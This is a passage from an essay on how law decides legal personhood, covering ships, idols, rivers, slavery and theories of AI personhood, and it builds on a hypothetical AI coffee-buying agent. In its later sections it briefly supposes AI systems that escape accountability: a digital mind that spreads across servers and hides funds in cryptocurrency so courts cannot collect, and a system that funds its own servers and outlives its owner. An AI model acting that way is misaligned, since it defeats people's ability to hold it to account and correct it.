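American courts will hear a case against a ship but have refused to hear one brought on behalf of a chimpanzee. Indian courts treat Hindu idols as legal persons, and New Zealand's parliament has given a river the same status. Yet before the Civil War, courts in the American South let people buy and sell human beings. These decisions look arbitrary side by side, but critics can mean at least four things by "arbitrary".

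A decision can be discretionary, meaning that somebody was free to decide otherwise, as when a council sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour but could have chosen 28. It can be inconsistent, as when a teacher gives two identical essays different marks. It can also be unexplained or unjust. A decision may deserve one of these complaints and not the others. For example, a swimming pool owner who turns away every customer of one race, and explains the policy on a sign at the door, is consistent and open but unjust.

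Decisions about legal personhood are discretionary. The jurist John Salmond called legal persons "the arbitrary creations of the law", and thought lawmakers could even make a person out of an imaginary being. The Supreme Court of India (2019) quoted him in its judgment on a disputed holy site at Ayodhya, and also reviewed why courts treat ships and idols as persons. Discretion is not much of a fault in itself, since speed limits are discretionary too. It matters more whether the decisions are inconsistent, unexplained or unjust.

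### Suing a ship

Suppose a foreign ship rams a pier and is due to leave port in two days. Its owner lives abroad and has no other property in the country, so a judgment against the owner might be worthless. Admiralty law, the law of shipping, lets the pier's owner sue the ship instead. The court can arrest the ship and, if necessary, sell it to pay for the damage. In 1881 the English judge George Jessel pointed out that a claimant could win such a case without naming any human being.

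The American legal scholar Bryant Smith explained in 1928 that making a ship a person changes how its owner behaves, not how the ship does. According to the Supreme Court of India, American judges in the nineteenth century particularly needed this device because shipowners regularly stayed out of the courts' reach and, under the ordinary rules, were hard to hold responsible for wrongdoing they hadn't known about. The US Supreme Court avoided both problems by treating the ship itself as the wrongdoer.

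A ship is a legal person only for settling maritime claims, and some lawyers doubt that it is one even then. They regard arresting the ship as a way to make its owner appear in court and provide security. On that view, "the ship" named as defendant is roughly shorthand for the owner.

The practical reason doesn't fully explain why judges personified ships and not lorries, because a foreign lorry that hits a bridge and heads for the border creates a similar problem. Part of the explanation is that sailors and poets already talked about ships as if they were alive, which made the legal idea easier to accept. The Indian judges thought this habit had more historical than legal importance. Treating ships and lorries differently is slightly inconsistent, but it isn't unfair to either.

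### Idols that own property

Judges in colonial India treated a Hindu idol as the owner of land given for its worship. The donor had given up the land, and the managers, called shebaits, were only supposed to look after it, so somebody else had to own it. English law would have required a trust, but Hindu law did not. British officials may also have wanted an owner they could tax.

Treating an idol as the owner of property had practical uses. In an 1888 case about a temple at Dakor, in western India, the temple's attendants claimed the worshippers' offerings as their own property. Justice West remarked that they treated the idol as a god when inviting gifts and as a block of stone when keeping them. If the offerings belonged to the idol, the attendants had to use them for the temple's purposes.

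The doctrine was firmly established by the time of the Privy Council's *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925). Three brothers in Calcutta took yearly turns worshipping an idol that their grandfather had installed. One wanted to move it to his own house during his turn, and another objected. A lawyer in the case argued that the idol was the family's personal property and, when pressed, said that the brothers' father could have thrown it into the river.

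The Privy Council rejected this argument. It held that an idol is a "juristic entity" that can sue and be sued, and that its manager has powers like those of someone managing an infant's estate. It also held that the family must respect the idol's will, as expressed by its guardian, about where it should be kept.

India's Supreme Court explained that the legal person is the religious purpose of the gift, which the idol represents, and not the stone itself. When a flood swept away one idol, the shebaits (its managers) refused to worship at its replacement because the original no longer existed. The Calcutta High Court held that the endowment had survived. An idol can also owe income tax, which its shebait pays on its behalf.

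In 1904 a judge in Madras wrote that, for practical purposes, courts could equally have made the community of worshippers the owner of temple property. The courts chose the idol largely because worshippers already thought of it as a person. The choice was discretionary, but the judges gave many reasons for it.

### The god and the land at Ayodhya

Hindus and Muslims both claimed a site at Ayodhya, in northern India, where a mosque stood until a Hindu crowd demolished it in 1992. Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born there. Litigation over the site began in 1885, but nobody argued that the land itself was a legal person until 1989. The plaintiffs in a suit filed that year included the deity Ram, represented by idols at the site, and the birthplace itself.

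The Supreme Court accepted that the deity was a legal person, which nobody disputed. The lawyers for the land argued that the land was divine too, because worshippers prayed to it and walked around it in devotion. If the land was a person, they said, nobody else could possess or divide it, and the mosque's history there would give Muslims no claim.

The court refused to make the land a legal person because doing so would wipe out every competing claim to it on the basis of one side's religious beliefs. It reasoned that the ordinary rules on time limits and long possession would stop applying. People could also make the same argument about any field where they believed a god had married or ascended to heaven, and judges would have no objective way to decide between their claims. The court also held that, in a secular state, a form of worship found in one religion should not defeat the property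 claims of people outside it.

The land also didn't need legal personhood. Nobody had dedicated it to a religious purpose, so there was no gift that needed an owner. Existing law could protect worshippers' access and deal with bad managers.

Because of this refusal, the court had to treat the site as property with rival claimants, rather than as a person that no one could own. The refusal did not decide who got the site. Rai (2019) reports in *The Ayodhya Dispute in India* that the court awarded all 2.77 acres to the deity and ordered that Muslims receive five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya for a mosque.

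A critic might call the court inconsistent, since judges accept worshippers' beliefs about idols without testing them. Idols differ because they own land under the same rules as everyone else, so other people can still challenge their title.

The judgment also discusses a harder comparison, between idols and a mosque. In 1940 the Privy Council heard a claim to a mosque in Lahore that had been in Sikh hands since 1762. The mosque itself was one of eighteen plaintiffs, but the Privy Council refused to treat it as a person. Granting personhood to idols but not to this mosque looks like favouritism between religions. The judges replied that Hindu law allowed an idol to own property, whereas a mosque was itself property, which its manager or a worshipper could already sue to recover. If that is right, Muslims lost little by the refusal. Equal treatment of religions would then depend on whether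 each can effectively protect its endowments, not on whether each has a legal person.

### The Whanganui and the Ganges

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* received royal assent on 20 March 2017. On the same day, a court in northern India declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons.

*Fluid Personality* (Collins and Esterling, 2019) describes the New Zealand Act as the first legislation in the world to declare a river a legal person. The Act treats the Whanganui as one living whole from the mountains to the sea, including its spiritual elements, according to Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*. Parliament passed it to settle claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. The local Māori tribes regard the river as an ancestor (Community Law, *Legal personality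 for maunga, awa and other natural features of the land*) and depend on it for food. Making the river a person let both sides avoid the more difficult question of who had sovereignty over it.

The Act protected other people's rights. It gave the river only the parts of its bed that the Crown owned, and the public can still fish and boat on the river. It also set up a fund for the river.

New Zealand had already made an area of land, Te Urewera, a legal person in 2014. India's Supreme Court refused to do the same for the land at Ayodhya, but the two decisions are compatible. The Indian judges feared that granting personhood would unintentionally extinguish rival claims, while a legislature can say in advance what happens to each claim.

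In *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand* (2017), India's High Court of Uttarakhand gave the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries the "rights, duties and liabilities of a living person" in order to preserve them. Sewage and industrial waste enter the rivers every day, and according to Natural Justice's *Ganges Case Summary* (2020), government efforts to clean them up had failed. Officials had also failed to comply with an earlier order about mining and building near the Ganges.

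The court relied on the rivers' importance to Hindus and on the cases about idols, according to a summary by the UN Environment Programme. Like an idol, each river would need a guardian. Ten days later the same court extended legal personhood to glaciers, lakes, forests, meadows and the air, as Dialogue Earth's *Indian regional court gives rights to nature* reports.

The comparison with idols was weak, because no donor had given the rivers property that needed an owner. After the Ayodhya judgment, religious importance alone would not be enough either. The government's failures were a better reason for making the rivers legal persons, since they suggested that the existing law wasn't working. But the guardians the court chose included the state's most senior civil servant and the head of the government's programme for cleaning the Ganges. The court also gave the rivers the liabilities of a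 living person, and it is unclear who would pay if one of them flooded a village.

India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling on 7 July 2017 at the state government's request. Media Vigil's *Misreporting on rivers juristic, legal persons and living entities* (2017) notes that the court's order was one sentence long. Temporary orders are often short, but of all the decisions about ships, idols and rivers, this one best fits the complaint that judges don't explain their reasoning.

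### Persons for a purpose

The main reply to the charge of inconsistency is that something can be a legal person for one purpose and not for another, so asking whether a ship is a person makes sense only if the purpose is specified. Christopher Stone, who argued in 1972 that trees and rivers should have legal rights, thought of standing in this way. The essay *Tool or Colleague?* explains that he pointed to the rights trusts, corporations and ships already had, and saw standing as something people construct to serve their values. His aim was to change how people thought about the environment.

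Judges reason this way when they interpret statutes. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993; text on FindLaw), a council elected by prisoners sued officials who had stopped giving free tobacco to inmates who had no money. A federal statute let courts waive fees for any "person" who swore he was unable to pay. The council asked for a waiver because the warden didn't allow it to hold funds.

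The Dictionary Act's broad definition of "person" covers associations "unless the context indicates otherwise". By five votes to four, the US Supreme Court held that the context did. Justice Souter found four signs that Congress had only human beings in mind:

- Judges could ask a lawyer to represent someone who couldn't afford one, but they didn't have to. Congress therefore seemed to expect that some litigants would represent themselves, which associations generally can't do.
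- The statute referred to poverty. Courts tested poverty by asking whether people could pay and still afford the necessities of life, and an association doesn't need food.
- An association can't swear an oath, so the threat of punishment for perjury works less well against it.
- Congress had given judges no way to tell when an organisation is too poor to pay, or when to look at its members' money instead.

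The council could still sue, but it had to pay the fees. In two earlier cases, the Court had read "person" broadly because excluding artificial entities would have defeated each statute's purpose. One of those statutes put the burden of proof on a "white person" in property disputes with Native Americans, and the Court applied it to companies.

A baby can't swear an oath either, but Souter answered that a child is clearly a "person" who happens to need a guardian to swear for him, while an association by its nature could never swear one. The New York judges argued similarly that babies qualify for habeas corpus because human beings in general can bear duties. The argument works better in *Rowland*, where Souter only had to decide what Congress meant by "person", and Congress obviously didn't mean to exclude children.

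The purposes of personhood explain most of the differences between ships, idols and rivers. A ship is a person so that creditors can collect, and an idol is one so that managers can't keep the offerings for themselves, so it would be odd if they had the same rights. But a purpose can be bad, and people can disagree about what a statute's purpose is, as four of the nine justices did with the majority in *Rowland*.

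### Punished as persons, owned as property

Courts in the American South tried enslaved people for crimes but otherwise treated them mostly as property. To convict an enslaved man of murder, a court had to find that he had meant to kill. The same court could then treat another enslaved man, with the same capacity to form intentions, as part of a dead planter's estate.

Someone who believes that personhood depends on purpose can explain why the law treated enslaved people as persons for punishment and as property for nearly everything else, even though this looks clearly inconsistent. Slaveholders wanted enslaved people to obey the criminal law but also wanted to own and sell them, and this treatment served both aims. The explanation is correct as history, but it doesn't excuse slavery, because serving a purpose can justify a legal status only if the purpose is good.

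Other legal systems also gave enslaved people some of the legal positions that persons hold. Kurki notes that enslaved people in ancient Rome could hold property with their master's permission. The American jurist Roscoe Pound, whom India's Supreme Court quoted, wrote that an 1833 statute classed enslaved people in the French colonies as legal persons while they were still enslaved. Legal personhood therefore doesn't guarantee freedom.

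In 1772 an English court freed Somerset, an enslaved man whose master had brought him from America. Selkälä and Rajavuori, in *Traditions, Myths, and Utopias of Personhood*, say the court relied more on the law at the time than on general principles of humanity. Nobody in the case doubted that Somerset was human. If English law had clearly allowed slavery, the same reasoning might have sent him back to his master.

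Wives had a milder version of this mixed status under the English doctrine of coverture, which largely merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's. He owned her movable goods outright, but Kurki notes that he needed her consent to dispose of her land, so the law did not treat the couple as one person in every respect.

### Testing six possible criteria

Courts and legislatures may follow a criterion that they don't state. One way to look for it is to test the criteria that people most often suspect against several entities that the law has accepted or refused as persons.

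In the table below, recognition serves human interests if some people would gain from it, counting the entity itself if it is human. An entity can bear duties if it can respond to them itself or, if it is an organisation, through its own officers. Disruption means the harm that judges or lawmakers at the time thought recognition would do to other people's existing rights and plans.

| Entity | Legal person? | Human? | Serves human interests? | Can bear duties? | Sentient? | Legislature approved? | Little disruption? |
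|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ship | Yes, for maritime claims | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hindu idol | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Whanganui River | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Newborn baby | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Land at Ayodhya | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Enslaved adult, American South, 1850 | Mostly no | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
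| Chimpanzee, United States | No | No | Hardly | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Outcomes matched** | | **3 of 8** | **6 of 8** | **3 of 8** | **2 of 8** | **6 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Sentience, the capacity to feel, is the worst criterion, matching the legal outcome only for the newborn baby and the land at Ayodhya. The capacity to bear duties, on which New York's judges relied in the chimpanzee cases, fails for ships, idols, rivers and babies. Counting duties borne through guardians as well as officers wouldn't fix this test, because every entity in the table could then bear duties, including the chimpanzee.

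Legislative approval explains much better which entities are legal persons, which is consistent with Banteka's finding that American courts cite statutes more than anything else. But it does not explain the personhood of ships and idols, which judges themselves made into legal persons.

Low disruption matches all eight outcomes, but it can't be the whole explanation, since making a particular pebble a legal person would disrupt nothing and no legislature would do it. Adding service to human interests solves this problem. The rule becomes that the law recognises an entity when this helps some people without upsetting too many others. No pair of criteria that leaves out disruption matches more than six outcomes.

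The rule also fits the law of slavery, which treated enslaved people as persons when punishing them but not when it came to their freedom. Slaveholders benefited from the punishment and lost little by it, but they would have lost a great deal if enslaved people had been freed. The rule works best when applied to one right at a time, as the reply from *Rowland* suggests.

This result calls for caution because some of the entries are debatable. Animal advocates may care about chimpanzees as sincerely as worshippers care about an idol, and Judge Wilson argued in Happy's case that freeing one elephant would not cause the upheaval his colleagues feared. The pair of criteria still fits the cases if we change either entry for the chimpanzee, but not if we change both.

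A perfect match could also be luck. Six criteria give six single-criterion rules and fifteen pairs, and joining each pair with either "and" or "or" adds thirty more rules, for a total of thirty-six. If each rule's predictions were decided by independent coin tosses, the chance that at least one rule would match all eight outcomes is 1 − (255/256)³⁶, or about 13%.

The rule also gives the wrong reason for some of the right answers. If a millionaire's widow gives birth to a daughter after his death, the baby ruins the plans of a nephew who expected to inherit, but no judge would ask how disruptive she is before treating her as a person. Americans also abolished slavery in 1865 even though this ended slaveholders' claims to about four million people. If personhood depended on avoiding disruption, we would expect them to have kept slavery.

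A two-part rule fits present law better. Every human being born alive is a legal person, whatever that disrupts. Anything else becomes a legal person only if this is useful to human beings and doesn't upset too many of them. This rule correctly classifies seven of the eight entities and fails only for the enslaved adult, whom the law of 1850 excluded from the first part.

### Which charges stand?

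In a 2001 student note in the Harvard Law Review on the language of legal persons, David Fagundes argued that courts express unstated values when they decide who counts as a person. Selkälä and Rajavuori quote his complaint that the subject is "grossly undertheorized", but they treat it as something of a cliché. They observe that writers keep announcing that nobody has thought about legal personhood while taking part in a lively debate about it.

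Fagundes's claim about unstated values is partly right. India's Supreme Court said openly that the rights of artificial persons ultimately represent the interests of human beings, and New York's highest court wrote at length about disruption. But judges rarely explain why usefulness to human beings should decide the matter for an animal that can suffer. A ship doesn't raise that question because it has no interests of its own.

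The complaint that decisions about personhood are unexplained is therefore not true in general, but it applies to the order suspending the Ganges ruling and some of the reasoning about animals.

The charge of inconsistency should also be limited to differences within a single country, since New Zealand and India can disagree about land without either being inconsistent. Within a country, differences in purpose explain most of the odd pairings, such as American law treating a ship as a person but not a chimpanzee. They don't explain why judges would apply a test to one claimant and relax it for another, as New York's judges did when they applied the duties test to chimpanzees but relaxed it for babies.

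The charge of injustice is the hardest to answer by making the law more consistent. Slavery was plainly unjust, and it would have been no less so if courts had refused to treat enslaved people as persons even when punishing them. Whether the charge holds for chimpanzees depends on what people owe to animals. A court could apply the two-part rule consistently to every chimpanzee and still treat them unjustly.

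## Can legal personhood be defined in a way that escapes the objections?

Gray's definition of a legal person contains no criteria that a court could apply to a new kind of claimant. Several writers have tried to replace or supplement it, partly with AI systems in mind.

To compare their proposals, suppose a chain of cafés puts £20,000 in an account and lets an AI purchasing agent spend it on supplies. The agent pays a roaster £6,000 in advance for coffee, but the roaster never delivers it and refuses a refund. The agent then sues the roaster in its own name.

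Today a court would probably treat the agent as the chain's tool. The contract and the right to the £6,000 would belong to the chain, which could sue without the court having to decide what the agent is. The case becomes harder if the chain has given up control of the agent, or has closed down while the agent keeps trading.

### What is wrong with the orthodox view?

Many lawyers believe both that laws against cruelty give animals rights, as the interest theory implies, and that animals are not legal persons. Kurki argues that these beliefs together conflict with the orthodox view, which treats anything that holds a legal right as a legal person. Enslaved people in the American South raise the same difficulty, because they could appeal criminal convictions even though lawyers usually classify them as nonpersons.

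A defender of the orthodox view could adopt the will theory and deny that a dog has rights. But the will theory would still give rights to enslaved people who could decide whether to appeal, because it bases rights on that kind of choice. Requiring a legal person to have both rights and duties would exclude the dog, but it would also exclude every baby.

Many civil-law lawyers would say that a legal person is whatever has the capacity for rights. Kurki replies with an imaginary woman, Solveig, who can own property and make contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without legal consequences. She has the capacity for rights in private law, yet it would be strange to call her a legal person.

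### A bundle of incidents

Kurki's bundle theory models legal personhood on ownership. An owner can usually use a house, sell it and keep other people out, but someone who isn't allowed to sell a house may still own it. Likewise, a typical legal person has most of the incidents on a list but needn't have all.

This table applies the list to four cases. The last two incidents are active and the rest are passive. A baby lacks the active ones.

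| Incident | Baby | Company | Enslaved adult, American South, 1850 | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong protection of life, liberty and body | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can benefit from contracts and similar arrangements | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can own property | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nobody can own it | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| Can be a party in court | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Can be the victim of a crime | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
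| Can suffer a harm that the law compensates | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manages its own legal affairs | No | Yes, through officers | No | No |
| Legally responsible for its actions | No | Yes | Yes, for crimes | No |

The baby has seven of the nine incidents and the dog has none, while the enslaved adult falls in between. Personhood is therefore a matter of degree, which also fits women's slow progress towards full legal status. Kurki treats being a thing as a matter of degree too, depending on how far other people can own someone or something. An enslaved person could then be partly a person and partly a thing. A medieval outlaw was neither, because the law stripped him of rights but nobody could own him.

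Kurki calls anything with a legal right or duty a "legal subject" and keeps "legal person" for those who have much of the bundle of rights and duties associated with personhood. A dog is then a legal subject, with a right not to suffer cruelty, but not a legal person. This removes the conflict, though partly by giving the orthodox definition of "legal person" a new name, "legal subject".

Under Kurki's theory, someone who hears that an unfamiliar body is a legal person can expect it to have most of the incidents, so the emptiness objection loses some of its force. But the concept has no sharp boundary, as Kurki admits. The theory sets no minimum number of incidents, and counting them would be a poor method anyway, because being safe from murder matters more than being able to sign a lease. A legislature can tolerate this vagueness if it grants incidents one at a time. A judge applying a statute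 that protects every "person" has to answer yes or no, but can look to the statute's purpose, as the US Supreme Court did when the prisoners' council asked it to waive the fees.

The circularity objection is more troublesome. The bundle theory describes what legal persons have after the law has recognised them. If the purchasing agent asks for standing and the judge counts the incidents it already has, the judge will find none. Refusing standing for that reason would let past exclusion justify more exclusion, as in Gwyneth Bebb's case. The theory gives the judge no better reason. Kurki (2019) says in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* that the aim is to provide a framework for the debate about AI systems, not to take a side in it.

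That chapter adds the restriction that a purely passive legal person must have "ultimate value", meaning roughly that it matters for its own sake. Kurki concludes that idols and rivers are not legal persons, whatever legislators or judges say, and would attribute an idol's legal positions to its manager. The restriction gives the concept more content, but it brings back the idea Dewey warned against, that a thing must have certain properties of its own before it can be a legal person. It also conflicts with Indian and New Zealand law.

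### Who has the right to the £6,000?

Kurki's 2019 chapter is more helpful about the purchasing agent, because it separates whose money is at stake from who can overrule the agent's decisions. Investment banks already use programs that trade with the banks' own money, and the banks must honour every trade. If the café chain's agent works like this, the right to the £6,000 belongs to the chain.

The chain could instead set up a subsidiary company with its own £20,000 and let the agent run it. The subsidiary would have the right to the refund, and its creditors couldn't normally claim the chain's other money. Kurki compares this arrangement to the Roman *peculium*, a fund with which an enslaved person could trade while the master's liability was limited to the fund's value. The master could take the fund back at any time, just as the chain could close the subsidiary. On this view, the fund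 in both cases extends the owner's legal personhood and doesn't create a new person.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has described a way to remove the remaining tie. The founder of an American limited liability company signs an agreement that the company will do whatever an AI system decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. Kurki doesn't vouch for the legal details but accepts that, if the method worked, the AI system would be a legal person. The roaster must owe the £6,000 to somebody, and no human or other company is left to claim it. It doesn't matter whether the agent feels anything about the money, so long as its trading partners can rely on it to act on the contracts it signs.

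It is less clear why the AI system, rather than the company, should count as the person. Kurki discusses a foundation that every five years replaces the AI running it, and says that the old AI would lose its claims when it stopped representing the foundation. If the same applies here, the right to the £6,000 stays with the company's account and passes to whichever program is in charge. The AI system then looks more like a company director, who has no right to the firm's unpaid invoices after leaving.

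### A three-part test

A judge who has to decide whether to hear the agent's claim needs a procedure as well as a list. Martin, in *Three Prong Bundle Theory*, tries to supply one. Martin accepts Banteka's complaint that courts have reasoned in circles about personhood, and looks for a better test in precedents about mental competence and contracts. An entity that claims a right would have to prove three things:

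- It can understand the right and choose to exercise it.
- It can understand and keep the duties that come with the right.
- Courts or police could impose consequences on it for breaking those duties.

"Can" here means that some physically possible and lawful series of actions would achieve the result. A woman who doesn't understand a long contract still passes if a lawyer could explain it to her.

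The purchasing agent would have to show that it understands what a contract is and can decide to sue. It would also have to be able to perform its side of the contract and obey the court, for example by paying the roaster's legal costs if it lost. The court would need a way to collect those costs. With £20,000 in an ordinary bank account, the agent might well meet these conditions. Martin would have the court consider only this contract, because nobody can perform every possible contract. A man in California, for example, can't perform one that requires him to be in New York in two hours.

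This test is a good answer to the objection from unstated criteria, since the lawyers on both sides would know what the agent had to prove. But a newborn fails both parts of it. Martin concedes that infants may have rights without duties, and calls the link between suing and being sued a rule of thumb, but this concession covers only the second part. A newborn fails the first part because she can't understand a right to compensation or choose to claim it.

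The difficulty comes from the precedent behind the first part, *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), in which the parents of a woman who had lost all awareness after a car crash wanted to stop her tube feeding. Martin relies on the US Supreme Court's point that an incompetent patient can't make an informed choice to exercise a right to refuse treatment. But Nancy Cruzan was still a legal person, and Missouri would have let somebody else refuse on her behalf, given clear enough evidence of her wishes. The case is about how to exercise a patient's right, so it gives little support to a test of who can have rights.

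The word "lawful" could also reintroduce the circularity, because the agent can lawfully sue in its own name only if the law already allows it to be a party. The court can avoid this by considering whether the agent could exercise the right if it had it. The first part then depends on the agent's abilities, which experts can examine.

The test may still repeat other faults in its sources. Martin wants it to be "backtest compatible", meaning that a reasonable person applying it to old cases would reach the same results as the courts. That is a sensible way to predict what judges will do, but it preserves their mistakes. A test fitted to English decisions about women in the professions in 1913 would have required a solicitor to be a man. Martin also cites the New York chimpanzee and elephant decisions, which applied their duties test unevenly.

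### The enforcement gap

The third part of the test is Martin's main addition. Suppose a digital mind convinces a court that it understands both free speech and libel law, then libels someone and is ordered by a judge to pay $100. It runs on computers in many places and keeps its money in cryptocurrency that only it can access, so the local sheriff can't collect. Fining the developer might bankrupt them without stopping the digital mind. The digital mind therefore has rights, but nobody can hold it accountable for breaking its duties. Martin calls this the enforcement gap.

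Under the test, an AI system's rights therefore depend partly on where it runs and where it keeps its money. A program confined to one server could claim fairly broad rights, but might lose some if an upgrade let it copy itself elsewhere. It could gain rights by putting its money in a bank or buying insurance. A commenter on Martin's 2025 post about the test added that AI systems might choose to make themselves punishable so that others would trust them more. The coffee roaster, for example, would presumably rather deal with an agent whose money a court can seize.

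Martin overstates the case in claiming that imposing consequences on human beings and companies was always feasible. Creditors have long had to deal with fugitives, penniless debtors and shell companies with no money, and courts began arresting ships partly because they couldn't reach the owners. A debtor who hides abroad is still a legal person and can still own a house. Anyone who says that being out of reach disqualifies a program but not a fugitive has to explain the difference. One could reply that most humans are within reach, but that would mean judging the fugitive by his species, as the New York courts did with babies.

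Refusing the program rights also doesn't stop it from publishing the libel, and its victim still can't collect the $100. But the refusal does prevent the program from suing other people while ignoring the courts' judgments.

### Which copy is the person?

Suppose somebody copies the purchasing agent after it has paid for the coffee, and both copies demand the refund. Martin discusses the reverse case, in which a copied digital mind owes money and nobody can tell which copy is the original. Both copies understand the debt equally well. Martin would make the copy that controls the original assets pay, because that copy can pay and a court can collect from it. By the same reasoning, the refund should go to the copy that controls the account the agent paid from.

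This rule works if exactly one copy controls the account. If both have the password, or each has moved half the money, it doesn't identify a single debtor or creditor. The law would also seem to be keeping track of a fund rather than an AI, as with the foundation that changes its AI every five years.

One reader of Martin's post asked whether the person would be the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a particular set of servers or a single session. Martin guessed at some combination of the weights, the text the model is working with and a setting that shapes its character, and proposed giving each digital mind a unique identifier at creation. The reader pointed out that a company stays identifiable when its name, owners and staff change, and that current AI systems have nothing comparable. A register could make them identifiable in this way, but somebody would have to decide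 whether a copy or an upgraded version kept the original's entry.

People might also make copies to take the blame for crimes. Martin suggests treating new digital minds as minors for eighteen years, with their creators responsible for looking after them. That would make it expensive to create copies for this purpose, but few programs stay in use that long.

### Beginning with contracts

Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor would avoid deciding every question about an entity's legal status at once. They use "legal subjectivity" for the minimal status of having, or being able to acquire, at least one right or duty. Their model is the unborn child in Italian law. The civil code doesn't make an unborn child a legal person, but Italian courts have held that an injury before birth can give rise to damages.

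Lawmakers could begin with AI systems that meet technical standards for qualities such as safety and transparency. The law would recognise the contracts these systems make, even if the resulting rights and duties belonged to their owners. It could also cap what owners must pay when something goes wrong. Novelli and colleagues think that once an owner risks only the money committed to the system, the change from legal subjectivity to full legal personality is well under way.

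At first, the café chain would have to honour all the agent's orders, and the right to the £6,000 would belong to the chain. A later statute might limit the chain's liability to the £20,000 in the account. Suppliers would then check the account's balance instead of the chain's finances. If the legislature later let the agent sue in its own name, the change would be smaller than it sounds, because everyone would already be treating the account as a separate business.

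Mocanu's *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2022) uses Kurki's bundle theory to analyse a related idea from German civil law, *Teilrechtsfähigkeit* (partial legal capacity). According to Martin's summary, another paper by Mocanu proposes letting a sufficiently capable AI system make binding deals with assets assigned to it. Compensation for any harm it caused would also come from those assets. The system would need technical certification and possibly insurance, and its income would be taxable.

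Gradual recognition lets a legislature see what happens before going further, but it doesn't answer all the objections. Legal subjectivity has as little content as the orthodox view's idea of a person, and Novelli and colleagues accept that it doesn't specify any particular rights. They also list many considerations that could justify fuller recognition, including cognitive ability, sentience, vulnerability and economic convenience, and say that none is enough alone. Because the list doesn't specify how much weight each consideration should get, two legislatures could use it and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

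The gradual approach might also encourage circular reasoning. Novelli and colleagues expect that recognising some AI systems could support arguments by analogy for recognising others. Martin imagines a future judge who reasons that a certain digital mind must be a legal person because it has traded stocks, which only legal persons can do. In *AI as Legal Persons* (2024), Novelli, Floridi and colleagues consider it unlikely that courts would grant AI systems personhood without legislation. But they report that some authors think courts could do so after AI systems had taken part in digital institutions for long enough to prove their legitimacy. As with the unions' history of lawsuits in *Coronado*, a judge would still need a further reason to give the AI systems rights.

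The café chain could more cheaply register a company and let the agent run it. Novelli and colleagues object that a separate company for every AI system might be costly and inefficient. This is plausible for a business with thousands of agents, since each agent's company would need its own accounts and tax return, but less so for a café chain with one agent that buys coffee. Registering AI systems as legal persons would also require paperwork.

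### Splitting the bundle

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community assigns to solve its problems, instead of looking for conditions that an AI system must meet. The idea of splitting the bundle comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed with Edella Schlager that communities can divide up property rights, so that a person may use a piece of land but not sell it. Similarly, an AI system could make contracts and face penalties without being able to vote, and without anyone settling whether it is conscious.

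The view is close to Kurki's, but Leibo and colleagues emphasize more how much bundles can vary. They also want every person to be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. A company has a registered office for this purpose. An AI system could have an entry in an official register or a cryptographic address. This would help with copies if the register had rules about who may use an entry.

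Leibo and colleagues worry particularly about an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner is gone and then harms somebody. They would let a court proceed against the system itself, as admiralty courts do with ships, by seizing its money or stopping its software. But such a system may still have an owner. In England, for example, the property of a dissolved company normally passes to the Crown. If the café chain dissolved, the £6,000 claim would probably pass to the Crown with its other property, though possibly no official would know that the agent existed.

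Suppose the agent keeps buying coffee for other cafés, which pay it in advance. A pragmatist would look for the problem that letting it sue would solve. If the roaster keeps the £6,000, the agent may be unable to deliver to its customers or refund them. The legislature could therefore give the agent an account and let it make contracts, sue and be sued. None of this requires giving the agent free speech or protection from deletion. If nobody depended on the money, there would be little reason to let the agent sue.

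Once the legislature has listed these powers, adding "and the agent is a legal person" changes nothing. The word also saves fewer rules than Ross's argument implies, because custom-made bundles share few consequences. Leibo and colleagues recommend discarding distinctions that make no practical difference. By that standard, lawmakers could often drop "person" and keep only the address, so that the roaster knows whom to repay. The emptiness objection is then largely correct but matters little, because no legal result depends on the word.

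The charge of arbitrariness is harder to meet, because a bundle can be useful to some people and terrible for others. Holding enslaved people criminally responsible while denying them freedom, for example, suited slaveholders. Leibo and colleagues also allow for obligations towards an entity, as with the Whanganui River, but they hold that collective recognition determines who is a person. On their view, an abolitionist in 1850 could demand that Americans recognise enslaved people as persons, but couldn't say that they already were persons and Americans had failed to see it. The abolitionist could still point out that enslaved people suffered and wanted to be free. Those facts didn't depend on the community's recognition, and any defensible way of assigning the bundle has to take them into account.

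## How have courts and lawmakers treated AI systems so far?

Judges have not yet had to decide a case much like that of the imaginary purchasing agent that sues a coffee roaster. The best-known AI cases are about whether a program can be an "author" or an "inventor". The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler brought most of them, and he wanted the resulting rights for himself, not for his programs. Legislators have dealt with personhood more directly. Some American states have barred AI systems from becoming legal persons, while Argentina's government has proposed a type of company for AI agents to run.

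### A picture without an author

Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his program, the Creativity Machine, as the author and wrote that it had made the work autonomously. The US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the Los Angeles Times columnist Hiltzik reports in *Judges find that AI does not have human intelligence*.

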